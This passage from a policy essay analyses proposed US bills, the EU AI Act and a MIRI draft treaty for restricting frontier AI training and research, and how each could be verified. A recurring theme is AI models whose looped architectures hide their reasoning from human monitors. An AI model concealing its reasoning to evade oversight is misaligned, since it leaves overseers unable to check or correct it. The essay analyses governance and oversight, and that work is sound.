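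The accord left open the possibility of turning its commitments into law. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, and none had passed. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models, but they differ in how much control it would have over how developers build models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
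|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposed by** | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who would test models** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Could the regulator block a model?** | Yes | Yes, by refusing to approve its release | Yes |
| **Could it forbid a method?** | Probably not | Only indirectly | Possibly |
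| **Status** | Proposed bill | Proposed bill | Discussion draft |

The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was mainly a disclosure rule. It required safety documents, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have no obvious standard to which it could add a limit on looping.

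Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If a regulator refused every model with a certain design, companies would soon be discouraged from building more. But controlling releases does little about models that a company keeps for its own research, where hidden reasoning and automated AI research might do the most harm.

The SAFE AI Act goes further. According to a passage quoted by Hashim and colleagues, it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. The center could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

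It is less clear whether the same powers would cover looped transformers. Inputs to development would normally mean things like computing power and data, whereas looping is a design. The regulator might have a better case under the oversight clause, since people can't properly oversee a model whose reasoning they can't follow. A company could answer that the clause concerns people's role in the research, not the readability of the model. The draft also allows government safety standards, so the regulator could set a minimum level of monitorability without mentioning any design. If Congress also wants to allow limits on architecture, it would be safer to name them in the bill.

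The SAFE AI Act's timetable is another weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most of the act would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Congress is very unlikely to pass it that soon, because the draft has only one Republican backer and any bill the current Congress doesn't pass lapses when its term ends in early January.

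### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, but it doesn't ban training methods as such. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

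Developers of these models must also document each model's architecture, training methods and main design choices, and show the documentation to EU regulators on request. This should cover looping, although developers don't have to publish the details. If a model poses a serious risk, the European Commission can require its developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. That could force one developer to abandon a technique, but the Commission can't use this power to ban the technique for everyone.

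The code of practice published in 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is more relevant to the dispute over Astra. It lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure, but doesn't forbid designs that make reasoning less transparent. The Act also generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so it may do little about a model that a company uses only internally.

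### Whether a ban would protect the leading companies

Critics suspect that AI companies want to limit competition more than danger. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Smaller developers have some reason to worry about rules that large ones negotiate. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the White House and leading AI companies agreed in August 2026 on a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models, and that the White House annoyed smaller developers by deciding not to publish it.

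A bill that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers adds to the suspicion. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the leaked draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make dangerous models harder to block. Amodei's proposals of 30 November were stronger, so the draft doesn't show the most that Anthropic would accept. But the draft is a good reason not to let developers write the law themselves.

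Supporters of a ban can reply that a law binds established companies and newcomers alike. A private pact binds only its members, who may then try to protect themselves by keeping newcomers out. But the same law can still burden small developers more than large ones. A $5 million audit takes 0.1% of a $5 billion research budget but 10% of a $50 million one. A ban on looping might also hurt small developers more, because looping saves memory and they tend to have less hardware.

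The wording of a ban can matter more than whether it applies to everyone. If Pachocki's figure is right, a limit of twice GPT-4's depth would let OpenAI keep Astra's design while stopping a newcomer from trying anything deeper. A ban on all looping would make OpenAI give up something it apparently already uses. Lawmakers should be most suspicious of a ban that doesn't require its supporters to give up anything.

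Lighter duties for small developers, as in the original FRONTIER Act, would reduce the cost of paperwork. But exempting small developers from the ban itself would let them build the models the ban was meant to prevent. If a technique becomes more dangerous in more capable models, exempting weak models would make more sense than exempting small companies.

The objection is therefore strong against an antitrust exemption, which would let the leading companies set limits among themselves. It is weaker against a law with public standards and an independent regulator, if those companies also have to give something up.

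### Foreign developers and open models

A country can make foreign companies that sell there follow its rules, as the EU does, but it usually can't stop them from using a technique at home. An American ban on looping wouldn't prevent the Chinese developers of Nanbeige and Ouro from training larger looped models. It could prevent American companies from using those models commercially, although enforcement would be difficult once anyone could download them.

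Nobody can recall every copy of a model once people have downloaded it, so Alaga and Schuett want developers that join their scheme not to release frontier models openly. Even that might not be enough to enforce a ban on looping, because someone abroad could download an older American model that complied with the ban and add loops to it.

These gaps matter less if hidden reasoning is dangerous only in the most capable models and only a few American companies can build them. A national ban would then cover most of the danger until foreign developers caught up. But the ban would also shrink the American lead it depends on, probably only a little if it covered looping but perhaps a great deal if it covered automated AI research.

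The American government showed little interest in sharing such limits with China, its main rival. In September 2026 the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but Trump said he hadn't wanted to go further because America was ahead. Rugaber and colleagues report that he asked, "Why would I want to do anything?" Under that policy, the benefits of an American ban would have to outweigh its drawbacks even if China never adopted one.

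## A draft treaty that would restrict AI research

A joint ban that bound both the United States and China would need a treaty. In November 2025, the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published the most detailed draft that would forbid methods as well as limit hardware. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* on the argument that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. They think even a 10% chance of this should persuade governments to stop, possibly for decades.

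Most governments don't share that premise, and a ban on one technique wouldn't require them to. But anyone who wants states to ban a technique has to decide who defines it and how to catch violators, and the draft proposes answers to both questions.

### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that every other state has reason to join. The two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A technical body would write the detailed rules, and either country could veto its decisions.

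The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Developers submit their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |

Developers could keep running existing models, but could not use more than 10^23 operations to train them further. The cap for training a new model, 10^24 operations, is about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed and a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the amount of computing.

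To enforce the cap, governments would move any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

### Who would decide that a method is forbidden

A developer could stay under the cap and still build a more capable model by finding a better algorithm. The draft therefore restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI [artificial superintelligence] or undermine verification of compliance". This includes research on training methods that would significantly increase general capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the computing they require. It also includes research on training spread across many small sites, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and more efficient AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

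A division of the technical body, with a representative from each member state, would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it. Nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish banned research.

The test is vague because it gives no number for a "dramatic" reduction, even though Scher and colleagues defend numerical caps partly because numbers prevent disputes about wording. Looped transformers, for example, might be allowed, since looping seems to save only a modest amount of training computation. Their effect on people's ability to follow a model's reasoning probably wouldn't count against them, because the test concerns only a method's effect on capabilities and on inspectors' ability to enforce the treaty. A treaty would need another category to restrict hidden reasoning.

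The draft would also restrict training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations to a list of approved techniques. A new architecture would be illegal at that scale until the technical body added it to the list, so the burden of proof would be on the developer.

The two vetoes would have opposite effects. Either superpower could stop the technical body from banning research in which it was ahead, much as the United States protected its lead in missiles with multiple warheads. But either could also keep a new technique off the approved list, so the list is the more effective way to ban a particular technique.

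It still has a gap because it covers only methods that change a model's parameters. A developer could train a looped model with approved techniques and then run it with many more loops, as Huginn's makers did. A rule against hidden reasoning would have to cover how developers run models as well as how they train them.

### How better algorithms weaken a cap

Suppose someone discovers an algorithm that trains an equally good model with a quarter of the computing. A legal run at the cap of 10^24 operations would then produce a model that previously needed 4 × 10^24. To keep capabilities where they were, the technical body would have to cut the cap to 2.5 × 10^23, and inspectors would have to find groups of chips a quarter of the size.

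Smaller groups are much harder to find. The times in this table follow from the draft's own figures:

| H100 chips | Time to train a model at the cap | Time for an equal model after a fourfold gain | Can other countries find the chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 7 hours | Probably |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | 29 days | Difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | 6 months | Very difficult |

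Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, the computing needed falls to a quarter in about 15 months. After a little over four years, a run of 10^22 operations would match one at the original cap. Sixteen H100s can complete a run of that size in about a week, and nobody would have to approve it.

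Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer alone cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2. A jump like that could make the cap far too high before inspectors knew about the advance.

The cap in turn makes secret research less dangerous, because a violator with a better algorithm still needs chips. If one country secretly looped its models while obeying the cap, the savings that *SMELT* estimated would give it the equivalent of 7 to 22 per cent more computing. A treaty meant to limit capabilities could still work despite a gain of that size, but not despite a secret discovery as important as the transformer. Secret looping would do more damage to a treaty meant to keep reasoning readable, because a technique that saves little computing can still hide a lot of reasoning.

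### Why methods are harder to verify than chips

An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. The supply chain is also narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Even so, chips are hard to count, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

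An algorithm needs no factory or power line, and anyone with the code can copy it in seconds. If inspectors find and delete one copy, they can't know whether others remain. With the proposed verification measures, inspectors would therefore learn much less about algorithms than about chips.

**Monitoring of computing sites.** Cameras and measurements of power and network traffic can help show whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one, because training needs much faster connections between chips. These methods can't reliably distinguish a looped transformer from an ordinary one. Inspectors could do that by reading the code, then rerunning part of the work to check that the developer had used that code. This would provide the best evidence about a technique, but it would cover only sites known to inspectors and runs large enough to need approval.

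Smaller runs are enough for serious research. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. With 10^22 operations, a developer could train a one-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The Full-Bandwidth Transformer, which carries a hidden state from token to token, was that size.

The technical body could test models that developers had trained legally. If a model performed far better than its code and data should allow, its developer might have used a hidden method. The test wouldn't show which method, and good data can produce the same result.

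A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval. The host could erase a program in that time, though it could not move thousands of chips unnoticed. The council's approval would have to be unanimous, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory, much as the Soviet Union could block complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention. This is the draft's most serious weakness, because these are the two countries that most need to check on each other.

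**Interviews.** American and Chinese officials could question researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced models. If 50 of those people suddenly left their jobs and stopped publishing, that would suggest a secret project. Learning what they were working on would be harder, because the draft lets a researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, and few people would confess to a secret state project in front of one of that state's officials.

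A whistleblower can name the technique and hand over the code. The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, void any contract that forbids them to speak, and offer asylum to them and their families. The leak about Astra's design suggests that whistleblowers can expose methods, but that source was talking to an American reporter about a company, and someone exposing a military programme would risk far more.

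**Intelligence.** Spies and intercepted messages could reveal a method that a government had hidden from inspectors. But another government that obtained this evidence might be unable to share it without exposing its source.

Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence might together deter cheating even if each is unreliable. If each had an independent 20% chance of exposing a banned project, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 49%. But the chances aren't independent, because a government can weaken all three by using a few loyal researchers in an isolated laboratory.

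Automated research would weaken them further, because fewer people would know enough to talk. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, which made it easier to let people keep using them. OpenAI's agents have since taken on a good deal of its research, so inspectors would now also have to check what existing models were doing. Scher and colleagues expected such checks to be more invasive and possibly infeasible.

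### Research freedom and surveillance

A ban on publishing and teaching ideas is a much greater restriction than a limit on chips. In a shorter 2026 version of the paper, Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that capabilities would otherwise keep rising under any cap, and that the only alternative might be to monitor consumers' computers. They expect little damage outside AI, though they admit the restrictions might have to be fairly broad within the field.

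The main legal precedent for the treaty's research restrictions is the American law on nuclear secrets, which since 1946 has treated certain information as restricted from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. The law's constitutionality remains unsettled because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have decided it. Nuclear weapons research also has few civilian uses, whereas a better training algorithm can improve almost any AI product. The argument for restricting research is strong if one accepts both the danger and the need for a long halt. Governments could adopt a narrower ban that forbids developers to use a technique in large models but still lets anyone write about it.

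Governments could also abuse the power to track researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the present course is worse, because whoever built a controllable superintelligence could gain unrivalled power. They say between one and ten people might control it. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries as safeguards against government abuse.

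The comparison is less convincing than it looks. It assumes that someone manages to control superintelligence, which is unlikely without a long halt, according to the paper. The surveillance would start immediately, and some of the governments running it already imprison their critics. International oversight might restrain inspectors but would do little to stop a government from using its own list of AI researchers for other purposes.

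### States outside the treaty

A country that refused to join could continue the forbidden research and attract scientists who wanted to do it. In a separate reply to this objection, the MIRI Technical Governance Team relies mainly on restricting access to chips. Members would stop selling outsiders AI chips and the machines that make them, and the chips outsiders already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would also make it illegal for their citizens to help with banned research anywhere in the world. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing, while those that didn't could face sanctions and bans on importing their AI services.

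This is a good answer as long as advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips. The team concedes that better algorithms developed outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in computing, but expects that a country with few chips would need many years to get there. A leak of a better algorithm from a member state could make this much faster. Export controls that stop chip shipments would not prevent such a leak, because a researcher can remember how a method works and describe it to others.

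### When suspected cheating could lead to war

If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the draft would let any member sabotage, seize or bomb another country's AI hardware. The member would need "credible evidence" that the other country was trying to build superintelligence or about to start, and could use no more force than necessary. Other members would promise not to treat the attack as aggression. The council would review it afterwards, but since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

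Scher and colleagues reply that frightened governments would consider force with or without a treaty, and that openly stating the conditions for using it makes both violations and abuse less likely. Attackers would have to publish their reasons and stop once the threat was gone. The treaty's procedure for settling disputes would give an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself.

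Clear rules might well prevent some misunderstandings. But the precedents cited, which include attacks on nuclear facilities in Iran and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, involved countries without nuclear weapons. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, could start a nuclear war whatever the two sides had promised.

The danger is greatest when a country is accused of using a secret algorithm, because it can't prove that it has no such algorithm, whereas it could answer a charge of hiding 10,000 chips by opening the building. Its accuser may also have only an informant's word. States that ban a technique would do better to limit the penalties for suspected use to extra inspections or the loss of access to chips, and rule out force.

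### What governments are discussing

The talks between governments in late 2026 were far from a treaty of this kind. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that many governments want tests before release, reports of serious incidents and closer scrutiny of the largest models. South Korean and Chinese rules single out models trained with roughly 10^26 operations, a hundred times the level at which the MIRI draft would forbid training.

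The piece also notes that in May the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a planned protocol with China to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. At their September summit, the two countries agreed on the incident channel and set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", in the White House wording quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither government's description of the dialogue mentioned limits on training or research. On 11 November, Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

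Scher and colleagues expected a treaty to come in stages, and the incident channel resembles part of their second stage. In that stage, the two countries would also exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other before large training runs. The countries would not negotiate limits on training and research until the third stage.

The United Nations has concentrated on evidence and discussion. Its scientific panel on AI released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, went further and called for common safety limits with independent verification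 (Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026)), but his office can't impose them. In November the new co-chairs were still planning a second Dialogue, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

Researchers disagree about how much of this gap is political. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States could still avoid provoking a race by working on safety alone and with China. They add that advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements. If they are right about China, a deal is more feasible than Americans who talk of a race suggest.

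The technical obstacles would remain even if both governments wanted a deal. Scher and colleagues think chips that inspectors could monitor securely from a distance are probably two to five years away, and until then inspectors would need continuous access to the sites. They think their plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but warn that it will become less so as AI improves. They admit that a secret state project could defeat it, and that leaders might abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves if they feared such a project.
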